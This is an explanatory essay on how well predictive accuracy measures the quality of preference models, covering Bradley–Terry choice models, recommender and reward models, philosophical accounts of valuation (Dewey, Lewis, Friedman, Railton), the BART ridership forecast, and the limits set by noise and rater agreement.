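# How well predictive accuracy measures the quality of human preference models

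## What a preference model is and how it is tested

A preference model represents what a person or group prefers by assigning a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. The options may be bus routes, films, social media posts or draft answers from a chatbot. A modeller estimates the numbers from a record of choices, but sets some of the choices aside to test the model. The usual measure is predictive accuracy, the share of those choices that the model predicts correctly.

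Forecasting what someone will do differs from valuation, which means judging how good an option is for them. A model could correctly predict nearly every film a viewer will start and still be a poor guide to which films were worth her time.

### From choices to values

A modeller can't directly observe how much a person values something, only which option she chooses in each comparison. If she always chose A over B, her choices would show only that she ranks A higher, not by how much. Real choices are less consistent. If she chooses A seven times out of ten, for example, the standard method uses that inconsistency to estimate how much more she values A than B.

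The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which economists know as the logit. It gives the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u(A) and u(B) are the values of the two options. Put u(A) at 2 and u(B) at 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability comes to 1/1.37, or roughly 0.73. Equal values give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding 100 to both values changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. A value of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

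An assumed link of this kind between a person's values and their choices is called a choice rule. This one, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a person picks the better option, with some noise. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways of arriving at it. One of the simplest derives the formula from the requirement that odds multiply. If a person picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, then she should pick A over C at 6 to 1. The same property lets a modeller predict her choice between two options that nobody has seen her compare. Ernst Zermelo first wrote the model down in 1928, for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. A rival model, which goes back to the psychologist Thurstone, uses a slightly different curve and usually gives very similar results, as Hamilton and colleagues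 note.

With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(u). Options with u values of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference in value affects the choice, and it makes no difference who did the comparing. The book adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of work showing that the standard fitting procedure recovers the true values when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model.

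### Fitting and testing

To fit the model, the modeller looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. If A wins seven of ten comparisons, the best-fitting difference in value is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, because the formula then gives A a 0.7 probability of being chosen. If A won all ten, no finite difference would fit best, because a larger one would always fit better. When there are thousands of options, modellers usually estimate a function that turns an option's features, such as price, travel time or the text of an answer, into a value, instead of estimating each option's value separately.

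A flexible enough model can reproduce the choices it was fitted to, including their random variation. Modellers therefore test it on held-out data, which are observations they didn't use for fitting. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020), a study of route choice, uses a typical split, with 80% of the observed paths for fitting and the other 20% for measuring the error.

Predictive accuracy is the share of these held-out choices that the model predicts correctly, where its prediction is the option it gives the highest probability. The other common score, log loss, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. On choices between two options, a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69.

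Accuracy and log loss can score the same pair of models quite differently. Suppose two models predict that a person will choose A over B, one with a probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.95. They have the same accuracy whichever option the person picks. Their log losses are 0.60 and 0.05 if the choice is A, and 0.80 and 3.00 if it is B. Log loss therefore partly reflects whether a model has the strength of a preference right, while accuracy barely does. Choice modellers have mostly reported log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed and summed rather than averaged. Machine-learning researchers tend to report accuracy, sometimes for convenience. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) used it because many of the classifiers it compared produce no probabilities.

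Typical accuracy is lower than a newcomer might expect. In *Fully Data-driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model* (2024), a model that learned its own value function predicted 67.6% of travellers' transport choices in the test data, against 64.3% for a model designed by experts. Its log-likelihood was also 8% better, so both measures favoured the learned model. An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025) reports a model of Tokyo commuters that predicted the right route in 55.8% of cases, well above the 16.7% expected from random guessing among up to six routes. Always naming the most popular route would be a harder baseline to beat.

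### Who uses preference models

Economists use preference models to forecast demand. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden and his team surveyed travellers around San Francisco and fitted logit models to their trips to forecast the use of BART, a rail system that had not yet opened. McFadden reports in Access Magazine that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15% of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. The model had misjudged at least one of the travellers' preferences, yet its forecast was off by only 0.1 percentage points. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) describes how models of this family remain important in transport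 planning, both for forecasting demand and for appraising policies.

Recommender systems rank posts, films or products for each user. When a user opens the main feed on the social network X, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and machine-learning models predict how likely the user is to engage with each one in various ways, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Each post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. LinkedIn's feed works in much the same way and predicts long reading times, likes, comments and shares, as its engineers explain in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026).

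A post's ranking depends on the weights as well as the predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives X's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, and reports that the weights X published in August 2026 lowered the reply weight to 5.0. If one post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, and another has a 1% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like, the first scores 0.32 and the second 0.285 under the 2023 weights. If the reply weight falls to 5.0 and the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.20, so the second post ranks higher even though the predictions are the same. A test of how well the system predicts replies and likes therefore cannot show which weights better reflect what the user values.

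A reward model is a preference model that scores an AI system's outputs and that developers use to train the system. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by having people compare two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to the results with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a whole response. Finally, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's policy to make high-scoring kinds of response more probable. A policy is the rule by which an agent acts, which for a language model is its probabilities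 over responses.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies ranking accuracy as the main measure of a reward model's quality. Ranking accuracy is the same as predictive accuracy. It is the share of test examples in which the reward model scores the preferred response above every rejected one. It is appealing partly because it requires only people's labels, and nobody has access to the true values. However, Shang and colleagues found that the connection between a reward model's ranking accuracy and how well it trains a language model can be weak.

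### Three things a model might match

All these users check their models against choices or comparisons that people have made. But one might want a model of someone's preferences to match any of at least three things: her later choices, her later experience, or her considered judgement.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fitted a choice model to the viewing of two million Netflix users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. A title counted as chosen if someone watched it for a set number of minutes. Out of sample, the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment. This is good evidence about what viewers choose, but the paper avoids precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to them.

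One such viewer might have a thriller sequel, a comedy and a documentary about a famine on her list. On Friday night she picks the sequel, as she does on most Fridays, and is bored for much of it. On Saturday she watches the comedy and laughs all the way through. On Sunday she watches the documentary and finds it hard to sit through, but a month later she decides it was the one most worth seeing. A model that ranks the sequel first predicts her Friday choice correctly. It would have to rank the comedy first to match her experience, and the documentary first to match her considered judgement.

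A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from someone's choices, such as the click on the sequel. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked; she might well have named the documentary if a survey had reached her on Friday afternoon. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes several meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a choice, which an observer infers from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels at the time. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been.

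Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him painfully every time he uses it. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between the two. His decision utilities for the toasters are therefore equal, even though his experienced utilities are very different. A model that gave each toaster a 50% chance of being chosen would predict his choices as well as possible. They also review experiments in which people with ordinary memories chose to repeat the more unpleasant of two episodes.

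Considered judgement is broader than remembered utility. The viewer remembers the documentary as grim and still ranks it first, because she cares about more than how an evening felt. Experience is not automatically the right standard either. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to situations where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion.

Platforms work from revealed preferences, which they infer from watch time, views and likes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) distinguishes these mathematically from users' true preferences. The comparisons used to train reward models are closer to stated judgements, often about answers to somebody else's question. These judgements are not necessarily considered ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make them under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators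 may disagree. A reward model that predicted every label correctly would match even the hurried judgements.

Recommender systems learn to predict behaviour on the assumption that it is a useful proxy for what users "want, need or value" (*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, 2026). This is surely true in some cases, but it seems not to be in others. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had their feeds ranked by values they had picked, the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. So a model that accurately predicts a person's choices may not be right about her experience or her considered judgement. Testing the model on more held-out choices cannot settle this by itself, because it only adds data about what she chooses.

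## The case for judging valuations by their predictions

Several philosophers and economists have argued that prediction is the right test of a valuation. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that a value judgement was a kind of prediction, which people test by acting on it. C. I. Lewis, a Harvard philosopher of the next generation, held a similar view and worked out how such a prediction can fail. From the 1930s onwards, economists defended a similar-sounding test, but they wanted to predict what people would choose.

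### Trying it and seeing

Dewey distinguished liking a thing from judging that it is worth liking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, a child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone has made no value judgement, and neither has a child who calmly reports that she likes ice cream. A value judgement answers the question of whether to go on wanting something. People mostly ask that question when they can't act on a liking or when acting on it has turned out badly.

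The encyclopedia's main example is a woman who can't digest lactose. She eats ice cream out of habit until she notices that a stomach ache follows and works out the cause. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. She wonders whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free kind tastes good. She decides that lactose-free ice cream is best, because the pills would be a bother and the substitute tastes just as good.

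Dewey treats her conclusion as a hypothesis that if she acts in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and she will value them. The encyclopedia sums this up as "try it, you'll like it". She can test her conclusion by buying a tub and eating some. If it tastes of chalk, or her stomach still hurts, she has evidence against her judgement.

A preference model fitted to her shopping before she discovered the cause of her stomach aches would have given ordinary ice cream a high value and correctly predicted that she would buy more. By Dewey's test, that valuation was already wrong, because she did not value the consequences of acting on it.

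Dewey's account is appealing largely because it needs no standard of goodness from outside human life. People learn what is good for them as they learn other things, by trying something, noticing what happens and revising their view. He also thought that people who judge well find regularities in past trials, apply them to similar new cases and correct them as they go. A modeller does something similar when fitting a preference model and testing it on held-out data, although the modeller's data usually record what people chose, while Dewey's would record what they liked after trying it.

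Dewey accepted that even the best-confirmed judgement is provisional, partly because nobody knows how untried alternatives would have turned out. The woman may be happy with her lactose-free ice cream and never find out that she would have preferred sorbet.

### Two kinds of disappointment

Lewis set out his theory in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He argued against logical positivists who held that a statement of value expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. He thought such statements were empirical claims and could be true or false like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* describes three kinds of value statements.

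A diner who says "this soup is delicious" while eating it is only reporting how the experience feels, so there is nothing to test. If she says "I'll enjoy another spoonful", she predicts that a particular act will lead to a particular experience, and one trial settles it. Lewis called this a terminating judgement. "This is a good restaurant" is a non-terminating judgement. It has implications for other dishes, other evenings and other diners, and no number of meals could prove it, although each one can make it more or less probable.

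The value a preference model assigns to an option is more like the claim about the restaurant. Held-out data can support it but never fully verify it. Lewis thought judgements about a whole life were even harder to verify, because nobody experiences a life all at once. He compared a life to a symphony, whose value is more than the sum of its movements' values. Someone could therefore judge each of her evenings correctly and still be wrong about whether together they made a good year.

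Lewis's most useful distinction for judging preference models is between two ways an act can fail to achieve its purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains that the expected result may not follow, or it may follow but lack the value the person ascribed to it.

Suppose a traveller pays extra for a hotel room because she wants to wake up to a view of the sea. If the room faces the car park, she was wrong about the hotel, but her valuation of sea views may have been sound. She still doesn't know whether she would have enjoyed this one. If the room does face the sea and she finds after a day that she hardly looks out of the window, she was wrong about the value of the view, and only this second mistake is an error of valuation. A more accurate hotel website would help her avoid the first mistake but not the second, which she should correct by spending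 the money on something else.

A model that predicted her booking would count as accurate in both cases. Predictive accuracy measures only whether the model predicted the choice, and both of Lewis's failures happen after the choice is made.

The two failures are not always clearly distinct. Suppose the view is just as she pictured it, but the room is above a noisy beach bar. If she expected "a room with a sea view", she got that and was disappointed, but if she expected "a quiet room with a sea view", she didn't get what she expected. So anyone who wants to isolate errors of valuation has to describe fairly fully what the person thought she was getting.

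W. V. Quine, who had been Lewis's student, doubted that predictions of this kind could be reliable at all. What pleases people varies so much, both between people and within one person's life, that he thought "pleases" a poor basis for generalising from one case to the next, much worse than "green" or "conducts electricity". Lewis had already rejected this sort of scepticism because it would leave nobody with good reason to think that any act would improve their own life or anyone else's. This seems right as far as it goes, since people do sometimes know what their friends will enjoy. How reliable such predictions are is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between ice cream and careers. The success of choice models on held-out data is only indirect evidence, because it shows that people's choices are fairly regular without showing whether what pleases them is also regular.

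### Economics without psychology

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that did not rely on utility as a psychological quantity. He later named the approach revealed preference. It starts by assuming that shoppers choose consistently. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she will not buy the other when she can still afford the first.

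Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she spends $10 on four apples and three loaves. She could have bought six apples and two loaves for the same $10. The next week apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she spends $14 on six apples and two loaves, although her old basket would have cost only $11. She has broken the condition, and an economist can tell this from her receipts without asking what she prefers, so behaviour alone can refute the theory.

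Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, gave economists a general reason to be content with such tests. Any useful theory has to leave out most of reality, he argued, so its assumptions will always be inaccurate descriptions, and it should be judged by the accuracy of its predictions rather than the realism of its assumptions. His best-known example is an expert billiards player, whose shots one can predict well by supposing that he works out the relevant equations, though he doesn't. On this view, the Bradley–Terry formula is acceptable if it predicts which of two films people choose, even if they don't compare numbers in their heads before choosing.

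In *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, Jack Melitz (1965) objected that the truth of some assumptions matters to the test. He distinguished the assumptions used to derive a hypothesis from "auxiliary" ones about the conditions of the test. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, every result of the test carries less weight, including the favourable ones.

Economists also probably want more than predictions. Liang (2025) reports that machine-learning algorithms can now predict bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models can, but adds that economic models are also meant to uncover the mechanisms behind behaviour. Friedman's defenders could reply that knowledge of mechanisms is valuable because it improves predictions when circumstances change, and these were the predictions he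 cared about most. In that case, accuracy on held-out data from the same circumstances is a weak version of his test.

Friedman's rule also has a qualification that is important for preference models. In a passage quoted in *La metodología de Milton Friedman*, a Spanish-language article on the essay, he wrote that a theory should be judged by its predictive power "for the class of phenomena" it is intended to explain. A model of demand is intended to explain purchases, so purchases are the right test. If an economist uses the same model to claim that a new railway would make commuters better off, the claim concerns a different class of phenomena, and the rule would seem to require evidence about how commuters fare.

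Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer closed this gap by definition in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay they circulated in 2005. In their view, economics and psychology address different questions. Economic models predict choices and don't describe what happens in the brain, so findings about brains or feelings can't refute them. When economists say that a policy raises someone's welfare, they mean in effect that she would choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer did not think it was an economist's job to improve people's preferences, as a therapist might. Other economists have tried to build measures of welfare that allow for mistaken choices, but Gul and Pesendorfer would still define welfare by choice.

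The position is consistent. On this view, a valuation is correct if it predicts choices, so predictive accuracy is an excellent test of it. But "better off" then loses most of its ordinary meaning. The man with amnesia would be equally well off with either of his toasters, even though one of them shocks him. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that they are using a technical term and that the shocks are a matter for somebody else. That is a fair answer from an economist who wants to know which toaster will sell, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide which toaster to give him.

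### The BART forecast

The forecast of ridership on San Francisco's BART railway is a famous success for this approach. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls looking for an "acid test" of whether a choice model could forecast demand for an entirely new way of travelling. The usual tool at the time, the gravity model, assumed that traffic between two districts grew with their size and shrank with the travel time between them. It was of little use for a railway that did not exist yet. McFadden's team instead worked from its survey of individual travellers, and went back to them in 1975, when BART was running.

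*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) explains how a model fitted to choices between cars and buses could forecast the use of BART trains. The model assigned each way of getting to work a value based on features such as cost, waiting time and walking time. The researchers estimated from 771 workers' choices that, for example, each extra minute of walking in a round trip lowered an option's value by 0.0689. Ten extra minutes therefore lowered it by 0.689, which roughly halved the odds of someone choosing that option, since exp(−0.689) is about 0.5. To add BART, the researchers described it by the same features and applied the same formula. This works because, in a logit model, the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is available.

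The model named the right option for 67.8% of the workers it was fitted to, while a rule that everyone drives alone would have been right for 55.6% of them. The harder test came after BART opened:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted, all options | Actual, all options | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
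| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden's published figures, including the celebrated forecast of 6.3% against an actual share of 6.2%, are the ones on the right. They match, to the decimal place, the figures Train obtained after removing the option of walking to a BART station from the test. Train removed it because the model had badly overpredicted it, forecasting that 7.5% of workers would walk to BART when only 0.6% did. In a sample of roughly 635 people, the model predicted about 48 walkers and there were four. With that option included, the model's forecast for BART was nearly double the actual share, and closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual share.

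Other forecasters had been too optimistic as well. *BART's First Five Years* (1979), the final report of a study of the railway's effects, found that ridership was lower than widely predicted. The figures on the right do show that the model did well for options that resembled those it had been fitted to. For driving to a station, for example, it predicted 5.3% and the actual share was 5.2%. But Train chose which option to leave out after seeing the results, so the close match is much weaker evidence than a forecast of 6.3% made in advance would have been.

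Lewis's distinction helps in working out what went wrong. McFadden's explanation was that the team overestimated people's willingness to walk, which would be an error about their preferences. Train's tests suggested that walking to BART had some drawback left out of the model. He found no significant evidence that people minded a minute's walk to BART more than a minute's walk to a bus. Train also found that the team had taken walking times for 1975 from a computer simulation of the bus network planners expected in 1980, which had many more bus lines, so the walks to bus stops came out too short. This is the sort of false auxiliary assumption that Melitz had in mind. It probably explains why the model predicted too many bus passengers, although Train called his conclusions tentative. A forecast can get the total right despite errors about the world and about what people value, especially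 if the errors cancel out.

Even a perfect forecast would have predicted only people's choices. McFadden would have counted it as a success if a commuter took BART every morning and hated it, whereas Dewey and Lewis would have asked how she found the journey.

Arguably, the two tests give much the same results in practice. Someone who hates the train can go back to driving, so the choices people keep making reflect what they have learned from experience. McFadden makes a related point with a sketch map. An optical illusion makes St. Emilion look closer to Bordeaux than Margaux does, although the distances are equal. He doubts that the illusion sends many wine lovers to the wrong place, because people learn to distrust their first impressions and add up the distances. He concludes that forecasts based on simple models of self-interest will often be approximately right.

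This is probably the best defence of choice as evidence of value, and it is quite persuasive for commuting. It depends on people choosing often, noticing the consequences and tracing them to the choice. The woman with the stomach aches bought ice cream many times before she connected it to the pain, and the man with the toasters will never make the connection in his case. People also make some of their biggest choices, such as where to study or whom to marry, only once or twice.

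### When the taste is the judge

Predictions of experience have their own weakness, because a person's satisfaction with the outcome may come from the same taste that is being questioned. Suppose a man who enjoys his rivals' misfortunes predicts that he will enjoy reading about a competitor's bankruptcy, and he does. But if he had begun to wonder whether this pleasure was worth having, his enjoyment would hardly settle the matter.

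Dewey recognized the problem when he wrote that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability" (quoted in Eames, 1961, *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*). He answered that people should judge a taste by its wider consequences, including its effects on their own character. A taste for other people's misfortunes tends to lead to cruelty, and the taste grows stronger with each indulgence. The man would have to predict those consequences too, and find out whether he valued them.

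However, a thoroughly cruel man could look at all the consequences of his cruelty and like every one of them. Eames raises a general form of this worry. If liking a thing and judging it differ only in degree, as Dewey came to say, then Dewey's theory may reduce judgement to immediate liking, with people judging one feeling by another. Eames thinks other parts of Dewey's philosophy can answer it. Dewey conceded that judgement stops somewhere, at "the brute act of holding something dear", but added that people can later examine what they take for granted now.

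That concession is less damaging than it may sound. The woman could use her dislike of stomach aches to check her fondness for ice cream without first justifying that dislike. Dewey's test works well when a person's tastes conflict, because one taste can then expose a mistake in another. It can reveal little when they all agree, and some experiences make them agree, as when parenthood changes what a new parent cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey's account of the good ultimately rests on what people with foresight and wide sympathies would desire. The cruel man's own satisfaction can't show what that is.

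### What she would want if she knew more

A rival standard relies on what a person would want if she were fully informed and had thought clearly about it, rather than on what experience shows. Richard Brandt developed a version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he called a desire rational if a person would still have it after "cognitive psychotherapy", which involves bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly.

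Peter Railton gave the idea a different form in his 1986 essay "Moral Realism". His example is a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie with full knowledge of the first one's body and circumstances, and asks what this adviser would want the real Lonnie to want. The adviser would want him to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he wants milk.

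An experience test would also reveal Lonnie's mistake, once he had drunk the milk. The two standards give different results when the person never discovers the mistake. Suppose a woman is delighted with her charming, attentive financial adviser and never finds out that he has been overcharging her for years. A model could correctly predict both her choice to renew the contract and her happiness with it, even though she would want a different adviser if she knew about the fees.

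One objection to defining a person's good as whatever her fully informed self would want is that this seems to leave out discovery. Fully informed people have no desire for more information, but learning, and growing through what one learns, is surely part of a good life for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this objection from Dewey, who thought that wanting to skip to the end of inquiry was like wanting to skip human life.

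Railton's version allows a good reply, because the adviser's wishes are for the real person in her situation. Someone who has finished a detective novel no longer wonders who did it, but she can still lend the book to a friend without revealing the ending. Similarly, a fully informed adviser could want the real person to keep finding things out for herself. This reply doesn't solve the problem of the cruel man. According to the encyclopedia, most such theories improve a person's knowledge without changing his character, so a well-informed version of the cruel man might recommend more effective cruelty.

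The main difficulty for a modeller is that nobody can observe the choices of a fully informed person. The standard still has testable consequences on a small scale. If Lonnie asked for water after being told that he was dehydrated and what milk would do to him, that would be evidence about what he would want with full information, at least on this point. A model fitted to his earlier orders would have predicted that he would ask for milk.

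## Noise, ceilings and strength of preference

People who face the same options twice don't always make the same choice. Someone who usually orders milk will sometimes order water, and a modeller who knows only what was on the menu can't predict when. So even the best possible preference model will get some held-out choices wrong, and its accuracy partly reflects how consistent people are.

### The accuracy ceiling

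Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability p, independently each time. A model that always predicts A is right with probability p, and a model that always predicts B is right with probability 1 − p. A model that predicts A in a fraction q of cases is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is a weighted average of p and 1 − p. No model's expected accuracy on this pair can therefore exceed max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling for a whole test set is the average of these maximums over its pairs.

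Suppose a woman chooses soup over salad 90% of the time, pasta over rice 70% of the time and tea over coffee 55% of the time. If she makes each choice equally often, the ceiling on predictive accuracy is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3, or 71.7%. A model reaches it by always predicting soup, pasta and tea.

A model that imitated her inconsistency would do worse. If it predicted soup at random 90% of the time, it would be right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and its average accuracy over the three pairs would be 63.5%. If she chose twice from each pair, her own choices would also match 63.5% of the time on average, so a model can predict her choices correctly more often than she would repeat them.

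The ceiling depends on what the modeller knows, because some of what looks like noise is missing information. If she always drinks coffee before eleven and tea afterwards, a model that included the time of day could predict her drink perfectly, and the ceiling would rise to 86.7%.

### Strength of preference

Reaching the ceiling doesn't show that a model has the right values. Here are three models of the same woman, with the gaps in value that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to their probabilities:

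| Probabilities for soup, pasta and tea | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss | Implied gaps in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 (the true ones) | 71.7% | 0.54 | 2.20, 0.85, 0.20 |
| 0.51 each time | 71.7% | 0.68 | 0.04 each time |
| 0.99 each time | 71.7% | 1.31 | 4.60 each time |

All three models are equally accurate. But if the 0.51 model were right, she would hardly care whether she got soup or salad, and if the 0.99 model were right, she would care as much about tea as about soup.

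Log loss distinguishes these models. Its expected value is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, so with enough data the model in the top row has the lowest loss. The 0.51 model does barely better than a coin flip, which has a log loss of 0.69, and the overconfident model does much worse.

A model can get the probabilities right and still get the strength of preference wrong, because the gap in value equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), only if the assumed noise is correct. Suppose the woman orders on her phone in a hurry, and this doubles the noise in her choices. Her log-odds for soup fall from 2.20 to 1.10, and she now picks it 75% of the time. A modeller who assumed the usual amount of noise would conclude that her preference for soup over salad had halved in strength, though her tastes have not changed.

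The assumed shape of the noise also affects the inferred gap, mostly when choices are very consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99.9% choice frequency implies a gap 3.1 times as large as a 90% frequency does, compared with 2.4 times under Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed noise.

A more serious problem is that some comparisons are easier than others. Almost anyone offered $20 or $21 will take the $21 every time, mostly because the comparison is easy, but the formula turns this consistency into an enormous gap in value. The same person might pick one of two job offers only 60% of the time, because the jobs differ in so many ways that she finds them hard to compare. By the formula, the extra dollar would matter to her far more than the choice of job.

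### How often people repeat their choices

Researchers can estimate how noisy preference data is by asking people to make the same choices again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". This is consistent with people repeating stronger preferences more reliably, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

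The reward model developed in the same study predicted 72.8% of choices on the "much better" pairs, the only ones on which the researchers tested it. This is higher than the participants' overall repeat rate but slightly lower than their 73.9% repeat rate on those pairs. A model's accuracy can also exceed the repeat rate. Someone who chooses A with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Always predicting her more likely choice is correct with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is higher unless she chooses completely at random or never varies.

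A repeat rate of 73.9% could mean that people choose their favourite in every pair about 85% of the time, which would also be the ceiling. It could also mean that they always make the same choice on about half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which would put the ceiling at 73.9%. Other mixtures give ceilings in between. So the model may have been almost at the ceiling or about 12 points below it. Even this range is rough, because it treats the two sessions as independent, and some participants may have remembered their earlier answers or changed their minds.

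Most choice rules also treat inconsistency as random error around a fixed value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings of chatbot answers often don't fit this description. In one dataset, a rater gave the same friendly chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in that dataset where someone scored an identical item at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the rater probably had no real opinion. In another dataset, raters scored how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, their scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of pairs.

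Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can carry information. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to say that she weakly prefers A. But a rater with no opinion and a rater who finds two answers equally good may both choose at random, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives both a gap of zero between the answers.

The errors did not simply cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this might come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that more ratings will remove the noise. Few of the widely used datasets can be used to check this, because they rarely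 include repeat ratings of the same answer by the same person.

### How often raters agree

Developers more often measure agreement between different raters. Raters can disagree because each of them is inconsistent or because they want different things, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which. There is some evidence that both matter. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared 17 sets of posts that people had labelled by sentiment, and in all but one the labellers agreed with themselves more than with one another.

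That paper also proposed that agreement between raters roughly sets the upper limit on a model's accuracy, and the idea is still in use. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The best model reached 65.7%. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound and concludes that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

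This doesn't follow, because agreement between experts, like a repeat rate, isn't a ceiling. Agreement of 71.4% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 71.4% to about 83% for predicting one expert's choice, and the ceiling for predicting the majority's choice could be higher. The model may therefore have had considerable room to improve. The third expert doesn't help to narrow the range, because the share of unanimous verdicts depends on p(1 − p), just as pairwise agreement does. Narrowing it would require at least four votes on each pair.

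A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which human raters agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters compared arguments for persuasiveness. Pairs of raters agreed only 56.0% of the time, but a language model matched the majority verdict in 72.0% of cases. A majority vote is easier to predict than a single rater's choice because it averages out some of the individual raters' noise.

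*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs judged by panels of five designers, gives two estimates of the highest accuracy a model can reach. The first is 74.1%, the average share of a panel that voted with its majority. The second is 76.7%, which counts a model as always right where the panel clearly leaned one way and right half the time where it was closely split. The paper advises treating any accuracy above 78% as suspect, since it probably means that test data leaked into training. This warning seems sensible, but the 76.7% ceiling is too low if close votes can be predicted better than chance, which may be possible.

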